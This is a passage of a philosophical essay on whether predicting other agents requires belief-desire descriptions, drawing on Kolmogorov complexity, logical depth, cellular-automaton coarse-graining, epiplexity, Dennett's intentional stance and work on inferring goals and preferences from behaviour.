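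Krumm and Müller add a conjecture that does not depend on speed. They imagine a cook who makes an omelette with maple syrup because he remembers his late Canadian wife, and ask whether a computer could reliably predict such breakfasts without containing anything that corresponds to the memory. They conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the output of any program must, for most programs, go through something close to a step-by-step simulation, however long it takes. They have not been able to prove this, or even to settle on the right formal statement.

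Strong claims of this kind would weaken the speed-up argument more than they support it. If there were no shortcuts for predicting people, a compressed description could not predict them in time either, and step 4 would fail. The argument requires targets that take too much computation to simulate in full but can still be predicted by shortcuts. The count of operations therefore supports step 3 better than irreducibility does, because it applies only to full simulation.

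### Predictions that the limits allow

None of the proofs rules out a method that is usually right. Lloyd mentions that programs can predict, with lower and lower error rates, whether other programs will finish, though each must still fail sometimes. Such a method may be good enough for an agent that has to act in six seconds.

A prediction can also leave most things open, and even Scriven's contrary chooser can be predicted this loosely. Someone with a hundred options will very probably not pick the hundredth, and Scriven allows that such vague predictions deserve great confidence. He also concedes that a chooser can defeat at most one fewer predictor than there are options. With two options, a second predictor who knows the first one's answer can bet on the other option, provided the chooser isn't trying to defeat both predictors.

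Lloyd's wife used a method that worked for one person, one restaurant and one meal. A general theorem about all deciders implies that such success cannot extend to every possible target, but it doesn't rule out hers. An agent has to predict only the peers it actually meets.

### Targets much weaker than the predictor

Most of step 3 no longer applies when the target is much weaker than the predictor. Suppose the predictor is 1,000 times as fast as the target and needs ten operations to simulate each of the target's. The speed-up is then 100, which is what the negotiator needed to compare ten replies over a minute. Comparing the 1,000 sequences with changes of course required a speed-up of 3,700, so the predictor would have to be 37,000 times as fast as the target. Greater power makes full simulation possible, but combinatorial explosion can quickly produce more sequences than the predictor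 can simulate in time.

Lloyd describes a thermostat as having two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and two outputs, which turn the furnace on and off. A person can simulate all of that mentally, so neither size nor time is an obstacle. Self-reference matters only if the prediction reaches the target early enough to affect it. The box with the two lights is about as simple as a thermostat, but any prediction announced to it is wrong.

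The predictor also needs information that it can't get by computing faster. Ismael points out that no set of facts about the past settles what happens next unless one also knows that nothing else will interfere. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so something that far from the thermostat now could affect it a second from now, before anyone nearby could learn of it. In practice people ignore such possibilities, and their predictions are nearly always right.

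Whether a target is weak enough to simulate in full depends on the level of detail. Two states are enough to describe what a thermostat is designed to do, but a gram of the copper in its wiring contains about 10²² atoms. No person could simulate even a thermostat atom by atom, so the predictor has to use a shorter description. The design stance provides one without referring to beliefs or desires.

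## Does a shorter description make prediction faster?

Step 4 of the speed-up argument is that only a compressed description of the target can make prediction faster. But a description's length in bits doesn't determine how long it takes to use. Some short descriptions take a very long time to use, and some enormous ones are fast.

The standard measure of how far something can be compressed is its Kolmogorov complexity, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in the 1960s. For a string of bits *x*, it is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer *U* print *x* and stop:

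*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits. Switching to another computer or programming language changes *K*(*x*) by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*. A string is random in Chaitin's sense, which Dennett used for the dot pictures, if *K*(*x*) is about as large as the length of *x*. The definition of *K*(*x*) sets no limit on how long *p* may run.

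### A world with one short rule

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, a toy universe made up of a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Time advances in steps called generations. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is for the next generation. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise, it will be off.

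Suppose a Game of Life grid has 1,000 by 1,000 cells, with opposite edges joined so that every cell has eight neighbours, and runs for a million generations. Listing its full history takes 10¹² bits. The rule, the starting grid and the number of generations describe the same history exactly in little more than a million bits, a compression of almost a million to one. But finding the last grid from this description alone means applying the rule to a million cells a million times. The run itself takes the same 10¹² updates, so on equal hardware the prediction takes as long as the run, a speed-up of one.

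Dennett uses Conway's Game of Life as an example of a world where prediction from the physical stance is perfect, since the rule has no exceptions and every cell is visible. Predicting cell by cell is tedious, though, and people who watch Life soon start predicting larger patterns instead. Four cells in a square never change. Three in a row flip between a row and a column. A glider is a group of five cells that regains its shape every four generations, one cell further along the diagonal. Anyone who recognises a glider can work out that it will have moved 100 cells after 400 generations. Applying the rule to the 25 cells in and around the glider over the same period would take 10,000 updates.

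This shortcut works only if nothing gets in the way. Another pattern, the eater, can destroy a glider in four generations, and so can stray debris. Dennett compares such predictions to those from the design stance, because they are sketchy and somewhat risky but skip the level of cells. (He goes on to imagine a whole chess computer made of such parts.)

A predictor who learns about gliders and eaters has a longer description of Life. The rule already implies every fact in a catalogue of patterns, so by Kolmogorov's measure the catalogue is redundant, and its only benefit is that it saves time. The catalogue can't cover every case, because gliders can carry signals, and one could build a general-purpose computer out of them. No program can therefore determine, for every starting grid, whether the pattern will eventually die out. Such a program could also determine whether any given computer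 program will finish, which Turing proved impossible.

### Two recipes and a table

Two equally simple recipes can differ enormously in speed. The first starts with 1 and multiplies by 3 a billion times, keeping only the remainder after division by 1,000,003 at each step. The second starts with a word and applies a cryptographic hash function a billion times, using each output as the next input. A hash function scrambles its input into an output of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Each recipe fits on a page or two.

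Squaring shortens the calculation, because multiplying by 3 twice is the same as multiplying by 9 once. With 7 as the divisor, squaring 3 leaves a remainder of 2, squaring 2 leaves 4, squaring 4 leaves 2, and squaring 2 leaves 4 again. These four squarings give the same remainder as multiplying by 3 sixteen times. For a billion multiplications, 29 squarings and 12 other multiplications are enough, a speed-up of more than 20 million times.

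Nobody has published a shortcut of this kind for the hash function. Its designers built it so that two rounds of scrambling don't combine into one equally quick round. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but computing the billionth output seems to take a billion rounds. Extra computers don't help, because each round needs the previous round's output.

Someone who has computed all billion outputs of the hash function once can use more bits to save time later. Storing every output takes 32 gigabytes and allows any of them to be looked up immediately. Storing every millionth output takes 32 kilobytes, and any other output can then be computed in fewer than a million rounds. The recipe alone is the shortest of the three descriptions but the slowest to use for prediction.

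Compression in bits is therefore not enough for a speed-up, and the full table shows that it is not strictly necessary either. Limited memory does make it necessary for large targets. No memory could hold a table of a person's responses to every possible situation, so an agent needs a vastly shorter description. Step 4 is more plausible if it means that the agent needs a description short enough to store and quick enough to use.

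### Measures that count time

Computer scientists have proposed several measures that account for both length and time. The 32-kilobyte table of hash outputs, which has 256,000 bits, is a convenient test case. Suppose that the shortest program for it is 10,000 bits long and computes the whole chain, which takes 10¹² operations. Another program, which contains the table and prints it, is 256,000 bits long but finishes after about 256,000 operations.

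Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed *logical depth* in the 1980s. It is the running time of the fastest program that is at most *s* bits longer than the shortest one:

depthₛ(*x*) = min { *t*(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* and |*p*| ≤ *K*(*x*) + *s* }

Here *t*(*p*) is the number of steps that *p* takes. With an allowance *s* of 1,000 bits, the program that prints the table is far too long to qualify, so the table's depth is about 10¹² if the hash function has no shortcut. With an allowance of 250,000 bits, the printing program qualifies and the depth drops to 256,000. Antunes and colleagues have shown that even a slight change in the allowance can alter the depth drastically. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly, and a random string is shallow because its shortest program just contains the string.

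*What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) gives a related definition. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be shortened by at least *s* bits. Any faster explanation of the object's origin would then contain at least *s* bits of ad hoc assumptions. Depth measures how slow the short descriptions are to run, so targets with little depth are better for a predictor.

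Leonid Levin's measure, from 1973, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

*Kt*(*x*) = min { |*p*| + log₂ *t*(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

This measure is 10,000 + 40 for the short program for the table and 256,000 + 18 for the printing program. The short program's total is much lower, even though it takes almost four million times as long to run. Levin was interested in finding programs by searching through all of them. Each additional bit doubles the number of programs to try, so in such a search one more bit of length increases the work as much as doubling the running time.

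Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* (2002) uses the same idea to assign probabilities before any data have arrived. He imagines a machine that runs all programs in phases and gives program *p* a total of 2^(*i* − |*p*|) steps in phase *i*. The probability of *x* is then

*S*(*x*) = Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ Σₚ 2^(−|*p*|)

where the inner sum covers the programs that produce *x* within phase *i*. A program that takes twice as long contributes about half as much. A predictor who uses this prior will bet on futures that are quick to compute, but the prior itself is not. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant that learns to predict a wide range of sequences. They proved that it cannot be computed in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.

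None of these measures is quite what the speed-up argument needs. The negotiator with six seconds to reply has no use for an answer that takes six minutes, yet by Levin's measure such a delay costs less than six bits. A hard deadline fits the case better. The simplest measure with one is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *T* steps:

*K*ᵀ(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* and *t*(*p*) ≤ *T* }

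Even this requirement is stricter than necessary, because the program must reproduce every bit of *x*. The negotiator only needs answers to a few questions about the other person, and those answers only need to be right often enough. Any program that can provide them by the deadline and fit in memory will do. Among such programs, a shorter one has no advantage in use, although it may be easier to learn.

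### Reusing earlier work

The programmer Bill Gosper found a way to run Life far ahead without losing any detail. In one generation, a cell can affect only its immediate neighbours, so an 8 by 8 block determines the state of its central 4 by 4 cells two generations later, whatever lies outside the block. Likewise, a 1,024 by 1,024 block determines the state of its central 512 by 512 cells 256 generations later.

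Gosper's program Hashlife, which he published in 1984, stores every block that it has worked out together with the future of its centre. When the same block turns up again, anywhere on the grid and at any time, the program looks up the answer. It works out a new block from the futures of thirteen blocks half as wide, some of which it may already have in store. (The name refers to the hash table, a method of looking things up quickly, and not to cryptography.)

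Doubling the width of a block doubles the number of generations the program can skip. If a pattern consists mostly of repeated parts, Hashlife can compute its state billions of generations ahead with a modest amount of work. If the grid looks random, almost every block is new, and the program still gives an exact result but can be slower than ordinary simulation because it has to store and look up blocks.

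Repetition saves both bits and time here, since a repeated block has to be stored and calculated only once. An agent could predict its peers the same way if they kept returning to exactly the same state. A brain with billions of neurons hardly ever does, so the agent has to treat similar states as the same.

### Summaries that obey their own rules

Coarse-graining summarises groups of similar states, but a predictor can calculate with the summaries alone only if the missing details do not affect later summaries. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how often this condition holds in the simplest cellular automata. These consist of a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours,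 and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

The two physicists divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single symbol. They then looked for a new rule *B* that makes two calculations agree. One runs the original automaton *A* for *N* steps and then summarises the row. The other summarises the row first and then applies *B* once. If *P* stands for the summarising, the condition is

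*P*(*A*ᴺ(row)) = *B*(*P*(row))

and it had to hold exactly for every possible row.

Rule 146, for example, produces rows that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a group as black only if all three cells were black. The groups then follow rule 128, which makes a group black only if it and both its neighbours were black before. A stretch of 100 black groups loses one group at each end per step, so it is gone after 50 steps, or 150 steps of rule 146. Anyone can predict when it will disappear by dividing its length by two, without running either rule. The prediction leaves out all the smaller structures, which may still be just as hard to predict.

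They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their counterparts with left and right or black and white exchanged. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspected that these failures were due to limited computing power. Leaving out the two ways that give every block the same colour, there are 65,534 ways to sort the possible blocks of four cells into black and white, and more than four billion for blocks of five. They checked every way of sorting blocks of up to four cells, and used a different search for larger blocks.

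Rule 110, one of the 240, can carry out any computation that a computer can, so Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as irreducible in Wolfram's sense. One of its coarse-grainings is perfectly predictable but almost useless. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white. If a block of five cells counts as black only when it contains this sequence, every block is white from the first step on. A predictor learns from this only that the sequence will not come back. Other coarse-grainings merge blocks whose difference has no lasting effect. With blocks of six cells, this reduces the 64 possible blocks to 63 symbols, and the coarse automaton is as complex as the original.

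Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in an automaton with 14 symbols that can imitate every other automaton. Its inventors had left part of the rule unspecified. When the gaps are filled in one particular way, a coarser version with four symbols tracks three kinds of lasting structure, all of which stay in place. A predictor can say where these structures will be after a million steps while ignoring the complicated activity around them. An irreducible system can therefore have a summary that can be computed faster than the system runs, though a useful one isn't guaranteed.

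The details that a summary leaves out may still have large effects on the target. In rule 146, changing one cell in a block can alter cells arbitrarily far away, but the change never shows up in the coarse version as long as the block's colour stays the same. Similarly, the stockbroker's order in Dennett's story is the same regardless of exactly how the broker's fingers move.

About a third of the 256 rules can be coarse-grained with blocks of two cells, which is surprising because the condition is very demanding. Each block has four possible states, and only about one in 16 million randomly chosen rules for four symbols meets the condition. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute the difference to Kolmogorov complexity, though they could not prove the connection. The rule for blocks follows from the eight-bit rule for single cells, so even a huge table for large blocks has a very short description.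 In their experiments with artificial rules, those with shorter descriptions relative to their size had coarse-grainings more often, and nearly all of the simplest did. This remained true when each symbol of the coarse version had to cover the same number of states, which excludes tricks like the one with rule 110.

This gives some support to the idea behind step 4. A target that follows simple laws is likely to have summaries that follow laws of their own. But the target's laws determine which summaries work, and those may not be the ones an agent needs. For example, rule 128 is little help to someone who has to predict single cells of rule 146.

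### Error and effort

Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted only summaries that are never wrong, but an agent can accept some errors. In Dennett's *Real Patterns*, a gambler named Jones bets on plain bar code and ignores the noise. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that is more accurate but takes more work, and he tells Jones that the simple pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that it can't be an illusion, since he is making money by betting on it.

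Some invented numbers show when each of them does better. Suppose Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%, and each bet wins or loses $1. Jones gains an average of 50 cents per bet and Brown gains 90. If Brown takes more than 1.8 times as long to make each prediction, Jones earns more per hour. But if a wrong bet loses $10 instead of $1, Jones loses an average of $1.75 per bet, so speed cannot help, while Brown still gains 45 cents. And if the next dot appears before Brown has finished calculating, Brown cannot bet on it.

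Dennett thinks this trade-off is everywhere in nature, and that evolution and culture have mostly settled it before any individual has to choose. In an example he borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Scientists make the same trade when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, or when they assume that everyone in a market is perfectly rational and informed.

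The best description of a target therefore depends on how soon the predictor needs an answer and how serious a mistake would be. This makes it hard to show that all agents need the same description.

### What a predictor short of time can learn

Jones and Brown draw the line between pattern and noise in different places. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, have given a mathematical account of how that line depends on the predictor's computing power. They consider programs *P* that assign a probability to every possible set of data *X* and do so within *T* steps. The best of these, *P*\*, has the smallest total of two costs:

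|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help, which is low when the program gives high probability to what happens. In the dot pictures, the bar-code rule counts toward the first and the list of exceptions toward the second. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, *S*_T, and the average number of bits needed with that program the *time-bounded entropy*, *H*_T. Epiplexity measures the structure that a predictor with *T* steps can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

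A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence, so the sequence has low Kolmogorov complexity. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any predictor limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy of the output is almost as large as its length, and the epiplexity is close to a small constant. The sequence has a pattern by Chaitin's definition, but a predictor with this time limit can't use it without the seed.

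Finzi and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict the states of elementary cellular automata after 48 steps, starting from random rows of 64 cells. The networks soon learned rule 15, which behaves periodically. They made no progress on rule 30, one of the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to coarse-grain. On rule 54, which produces structures like gliders, they kept improving with more computing power. All three rules are eight bits long, so the length of a rule evidently does not indicate how much of its behaviour a predictor can learn.

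In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predict the final row directly with networks that write out the rows in between. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better, and the epiplexity rose as the power increased. Above a threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped. The researchers think these networks had learned the simple rule and were running it, while the direct networks had to learn more and more about gliders and their collisions. They inferred this from their measurements and did not identify gliders inside the networks.

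If they are right, the predictor that is short of time has the *longer* description. This is the same trade as with the catalogue of Life patterns, and it runs against the wording of step 4. A being with power to spare, like one of Nozick's Martians, can manage with a few laws and a great deal of calculation. A being in a hurry needs many more concepts. (The researchers regard the drop in epiplexity as unusual, and expect that with natural data more computing power will generally reveal more structure.)

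Their definition also makes the speed-up argument's requirement more exact. *H*_T must stay low even when *T* is far below the number of steps the target itself takes. But *H*_T counts every unpredictable bit, whether or not it matters to the agent. In one large collection of small computer-generated images, more than 99 per cent of the information was unpredictable to their networks, including the exact values of single pixels. An agent doesn't need to predict details like that, as long as it can answer the questions that affect its choices.

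### Reading only part of a description

Even a good description is slow to use if answering any question requires all of it. A compressed computer file usually has this problem, because one has to unpack it before reading any of it. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) is about descriptions that avoid this. *Condensation and relevance* says that compression mashes all the information together, while condensation also saves space but sorts the information into separate droplets. Answering a typical question then requires only a few of them.

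Suppose an office manager keeps notes on 100 employees in ten teams. There is a 1,000-bit note on the whole office, a 1,000-bit note on each team and a 500-bit note on each employee, for a total of 61,000 bits. To predict whether a certain employee will come in on Friday, the manager reads the office note, the team note and the personal note, a total of 2,500 bits. If all the notes were in one compressed archive, the manager would have to unpack all 61,000 bits. If each employee instead had a complete file with a copy of all three notes, the manager would still read only 2,500 bits to answer a question about one employee. But the collection would grow to 250,000 bits, and a question about two members of the same team would require reading 5,000 bits instead of 3,000.

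Eisenstat's theory gives every such arrangement a score for each set of questions. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, the score is the total information in all the notes that bear on those questions, counting in each note only what the more general notes above it do not already supply. This total can never be less than the information in the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

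The summary illustrates this with 36 points on a plane that form four clusters in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the previous ones scores perfectly on the whole set but very poorly on most small subsets, because a question about one late point involves all the points before it. A model with separate variables for the groups, the clusters and the shape of the clusters comes close to the minimum for most subsets. It isn't perfect, because a single point isn't enough to determine the exact centre of its cluster.

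Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data match. Each concept in one, together with the more general concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other, and vice versa. A weaker result covers nearly perfect condensations. Two agents who organised their knowledge this well would arrive at similar concepts even if they were built differently. That could help a defender of the speed-up argument explain why different beings should describe their peers in the same way, provided the beings want answers to the same questions and a good condensation exists.

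The score counts how much the predictor has to read, but not how much it has to calculate afterward. A note that gives only the starting word and the number of rounds for the chain of hashes gets an excellent score, but its reader still has to compute a billion rounds.

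## Are beliefs and desires the compression that predicting agents requires?

According to step 5 of the speed-up argument, only a description in terms of beliefs and desires saves enough work and still predicts what an agent will do. There is good evidence that such descriptions compress agents well, but it is much harder to show that no other description does.

### A chess computer made of gliders

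Dennett imagines a computer in Conway's Game of Life, built out of gliders and similar parts, that plays chess against itself. To estimate its size, he cites the writer William Poundstone, who calculated that a self-reproducing pattern containing a general-purpose computer would take about 10¹³ cells. On a screen with cells one millimetre wide, that pattern would be three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a haze, like a galaxy.

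Someone who knows only the rule of Life can predict the next chess move by updating every cell. Dennett describes this as following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. Using Poundstone's figure of 10¹³ cells, 300,000 generations would require 3 × 10¹⁸ updates, or 95 years at a billion updates per second. Someone who recognises the pattern as a computer can follow its symbols and machine states instead. Someone who knows that it is playing chess can look for a good move for White.

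Predicting in this last way requires a key to which groups of cells stand for which pieces and moves. With the key, the predictor can also translate "rook takes queen" back into the stream of gliders that should appear next. The prediction will fail if the program plays badly, or if stray debris wrecks the machine during the game.

The saving is enormous partly because the prediction contains so little information. Picking out one of thirty legal moves takes about 4.9 bits, while describing the full state of the grid takes 10¹³ bits. Dennett says the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. That leaves three of the thirty, so the predictor gains 3.3 of the 4.9 bits, but these are the bits that matter to someone playing against the machine.

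Dennett compares two ways to predict the machine's move, looking for a good move and updating every cell, but one could also run the chess program itself. The program is a far shorter description of the machine than the grid is, and anyone with a copy could run it on a laptop and get the exact move, even when that move is a blunder. The example therefore shows that predicting cell by cell is hopeless, but not that beliefs and desires are the only alternative. People are a better test of whether prediction requires beliefs and desires, because nobody has a copy of another person's program.

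### What goals save

In Dennett's example with a person, it is easy to predict that someone will duck if they see a brick coming. He thinks it will always be intractable to predict this by tracing the photons from the brick to the eye and the neurotransmitters from the optic nerve to the motor nerves. He is surely right, but the example only weakly supports step 5, because "People duck when something flies at their head" predicts the same thing without mentioning beliefs.

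A footnote in the same paper contains a better example. Dennett asks how well a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a crowd in New York and in Tokyo. The sign more reliably makes people in New York believe that lunch is free, and the size of the crowd depends much more on what people take the sign to mean than on its typeface. A predictor who considered only the shapes of letters would need a separate rule for every typeface and handwriting, and another for a waiter shouting the offer in the street. The belief that lunch is free covers all these cases, as well as the many ways people might respond, such as crossing the road or phoning a hungry friend.

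Goals also save bits because a predictor can combine them with what it already knows about the target's surroundings. Suppose a mouse runs through 100 mazes and has to turn left or right at 20 junctions in each. A list of its turns takes 2,000 bits. "It knows the way and wants the cheese" takes a few words and predicts every turn, provided that the predictor has a map of each maze. The maps may take far more than 2,000 bits, but a predictor who lives among the same walls needs them anyway. If someone moves the cheese, the list is useless and the description in terms of goals still works. (Working out the turns from the map takes computation, which is a separate cost.)

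Dennett also explains why patterns like this should exist. Evolution and learning tend to produce creatures that follow good rules of behaviour, even if the rules aren't represented inside them, much as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics. He thinks the patterns also pass a practical test, which is whether people can profit by betting on them. The elaborate patterns that astrologers see in events fail this test, since people have got rich by selling astrological predictions but not by betting on them.

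### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. The paper describes a system as a device by directly specifying how it responds to its inputs, and as an agent by specifying what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead, is easier to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go, because its description as a device is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

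Let *x* be the inputs that a system has received and *y* the outputs it has produced. *M*_d(*y*|*x*) is the probability of those outputs averaged over many possible devices, and *M*_g(*y*|*x*) is the same average over agents with different goals. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_g(*y*|*x*) / (*M*_g(*y*|*x*) + *M*_d(*y*|*x*))

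Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices choose each move from the kind of cell in front and the direction of the last move. These inputs have 24 combinations, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices without random errors. Their agents take a shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional wrong moves. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by more than 900 to one. When it ran in circles, the calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to one.

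The probabilities also show how well each kind of description compresses the path, since a path with probability *P* takes log₂(1/*P*) bits to record. A plain list takes two bits per move, since there are four directions. Converted into bits, three of the results are:

| Path | Plain list | With the device model | With the agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 moves | 50 | 26 | 54 |
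| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 moves | 132 | 121 | 104 |
| Random moves, 100 moves | 200 | 204 | 208 |

Describing the circling triangle as an agent takes more bits than listing its moves. For the path to the blue balloon, the agent model saves more than twice as many bits as the device model, even though the triangle took 66 moves when 36 would have been enough. Neither model compresses the random path. The formula still gives a 92 per cent probability that the random triangle is a device, because it divides all the probability between agent and device.

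In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A model of agents with one fixed goal needed 133 bits to describe this path, and a model of devices needed 93. A model of agents that sometimes change their minds needed only 44. So an intentional description can fail because it is too simple, rather than because the target has no goals.

These results compare two families of models. The agent model includes a map of the whole grid and only four possible goals, while the device model receives one cell at a time as input. A device with a memory for places might do much better. Orseau and colleagues point out that the contrast also fades if the observer counts only bits and ignores computing time. Adding a planning program to any agent's description turns the agent into a device, and that program is the same length for every agent. Counting time prevents this,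 but then the agent model has an unfair advantage, because its planning time isn't counted. They suggest making up for that with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. A predictor with limited time has to do the planning itself, so the result of such a comparison depends on how much weight the observer gives to planning.

### A goal for every behaviour

Every deterministic system behaves like a perfect agent if an observer may attribute any goals and beliefs to it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The observer imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, sends back inputs and sometimes signals success, though the system cannot see this signal. This imagined environment, called a *teleo-environment*, represents both the system's beliefs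 and its goal, and it need not resemble the real one. The observer may attribute a teleo-environment to the system if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed in it at least once.

McGregor and colleagues proved that for every deterministic behaviour, there is a teleo-environment in which it is the only optimal behaviour. The observer can find one by attributing to the system the belief that it must do exactly what it does, and that any departure would make success impossible. For example, the observer can attribute to the circling triangle the belief that it must move in circles to succeed.

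The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether one can tell agents from other things by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do. Compression provides a partial answer. A belief that spells out a whole behaviour is as long as the behaviour, so attributing it saves nothing. Attributing beliefs and desires to Dennett's lectern also saves nothing, because he chose them to fit what everyone already knew. Attributing a goal saves work only if the goal is short and accounts for a lot of behaviour. However, a goal's length depends on the language the observer uses to state it. Orseau and colleagues made "reach the blue balloon" short to state by putting it on a list of four goals.

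McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, which is that the intentional stance works much better than the physical stance for some systems and not for others. The theory determines which beliefs an observer may attribute without contradiction, but not which are useful. They suspect the explanation involves the limited resources of real agents.

Another of their results is more helpful to the speed-up argument. If a system behaves optimally for some beliefs and goal, then after its next action and input, it behaves optimally for an updated version of them. A predictor can therefore update its description of the system instead of starting again. The update follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an agent has already succeeded and is now in room X, where button A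 brings another success. Otherwise it is in room Y, where only button B brings success. The agent cannot tell the rooms apart. If it wants to succeed at least once, it should press B, because its choice matters only in room Y. A predictor who considered only the agent's most likely location would expect it to press A.

This updating does not work for every agent with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues give a version of the absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle about someone who cannot remember which exits they have passed. The driver's best strategy is to choose at random, and no beliefs that update in this way fit that strategy. Real peers forget things too, so a predictor may sometimes have to work out their beliefs afresh.

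### Goals and ways of planning

Even when an intentional description is short and predicts perfectly, it may attribute the wrong goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an observer who wants to find out what a person wants from what the person does. The person's policy π assigns an action to every situation. The observer tries to explain it by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into a policy and includes all the person's biases. Any pair with *p*(*R*) = π fits. Four of the pairs that fit are these:

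- The person has a planner that produces π whatever the rewards are, and wants nothing.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The person has the opposite of their real goals, −*R*, and a planner that pursues the opposite of any goals it receives.

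Suppose Dennett's mouse has a cat on its left and cheese on its right, and values going right at 1 and going left at −1. If it always picks the option it values most, it goes right. If its values are reversed, so that it wants to meet the cat, but it always picks the option it values least, it still goes right.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that these strange explanations are at most slightly more complicated than the sensible one, if complexity is measured by the length of the shortest program. A short program can obtain π from any pair that fits, including the simplest, by applying the pair's planner to its rewards. Another short program can build any of the first three pairs in the list from π. Each of those three pairs is therefore at most a small constant number of bits longer than the simplest pair. Reversing both the goals and the planner also takes only a few bits. The constant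 depends on the programming language, so the result holds for languages in which these operations are easy to write.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. A full account of human planning would have to include every bias and its exact strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

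None of this counts against the accuracy of intentional predictions. The proof starts with an observer who knows the whole policy and can already predict everything the person will do, and all the pairs that fit the policy give the same predictions. The pairs differ in what they imply would be good for the person. Either explanation of the mouse predicts which way it will go, but someone who wants to help it needs to know whether it likes cheese or cats. This difference matters for the AI systems that concerned Armstrong and Mindermann, which are meant to serve human goals.

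The result counts against the idea that a predictor looking for the shortest description will end up with ordinary beliefs and desires. The first pair in the list is hardly an intentional description, since it puts the whole behaviour into the planner and leaves the goals empty. The pairs are no longer equally useful when a predictor sees only a small part of a policy, as real predictors do. A mouse that likes doing what it has been seen to do could do anything in a new maze, while a mouse that wants cheese will look for the cheese. A mouse with both its goals and its planning reversed will also look for the cheese, so more observations of this kind do not rule out that description.

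People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone. But the conclusion of the speed-up argument applies to any intelligent being, and one without these assumptions might predict people equally well from a description that no human would accept.

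### People who reason badly

The intentional stance assumes that its target is rational, but people make mistakes. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in 1981, argued that this leaves Dennett unable to describe ordinary events. For example, an astronaut might set the controls wrongly and send his spacecraft into a spin because he slipped up in a hand calculation, or because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations make sense, but an ideally rational agent would make neither mistake. Similarly, when a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich too little change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he values a quarter at 23 cents or wants to cheat.

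Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. According to the stricter one, a predictor cannot coherently describe someone with contradictory beliefs from the intentional stance, and so has to fall back on the design or physical stance. On this view, such cases should be rare, because natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich objected that natural selection can also favour false beliefs. An animal that once fell ill after eating something may be better off treating all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless.

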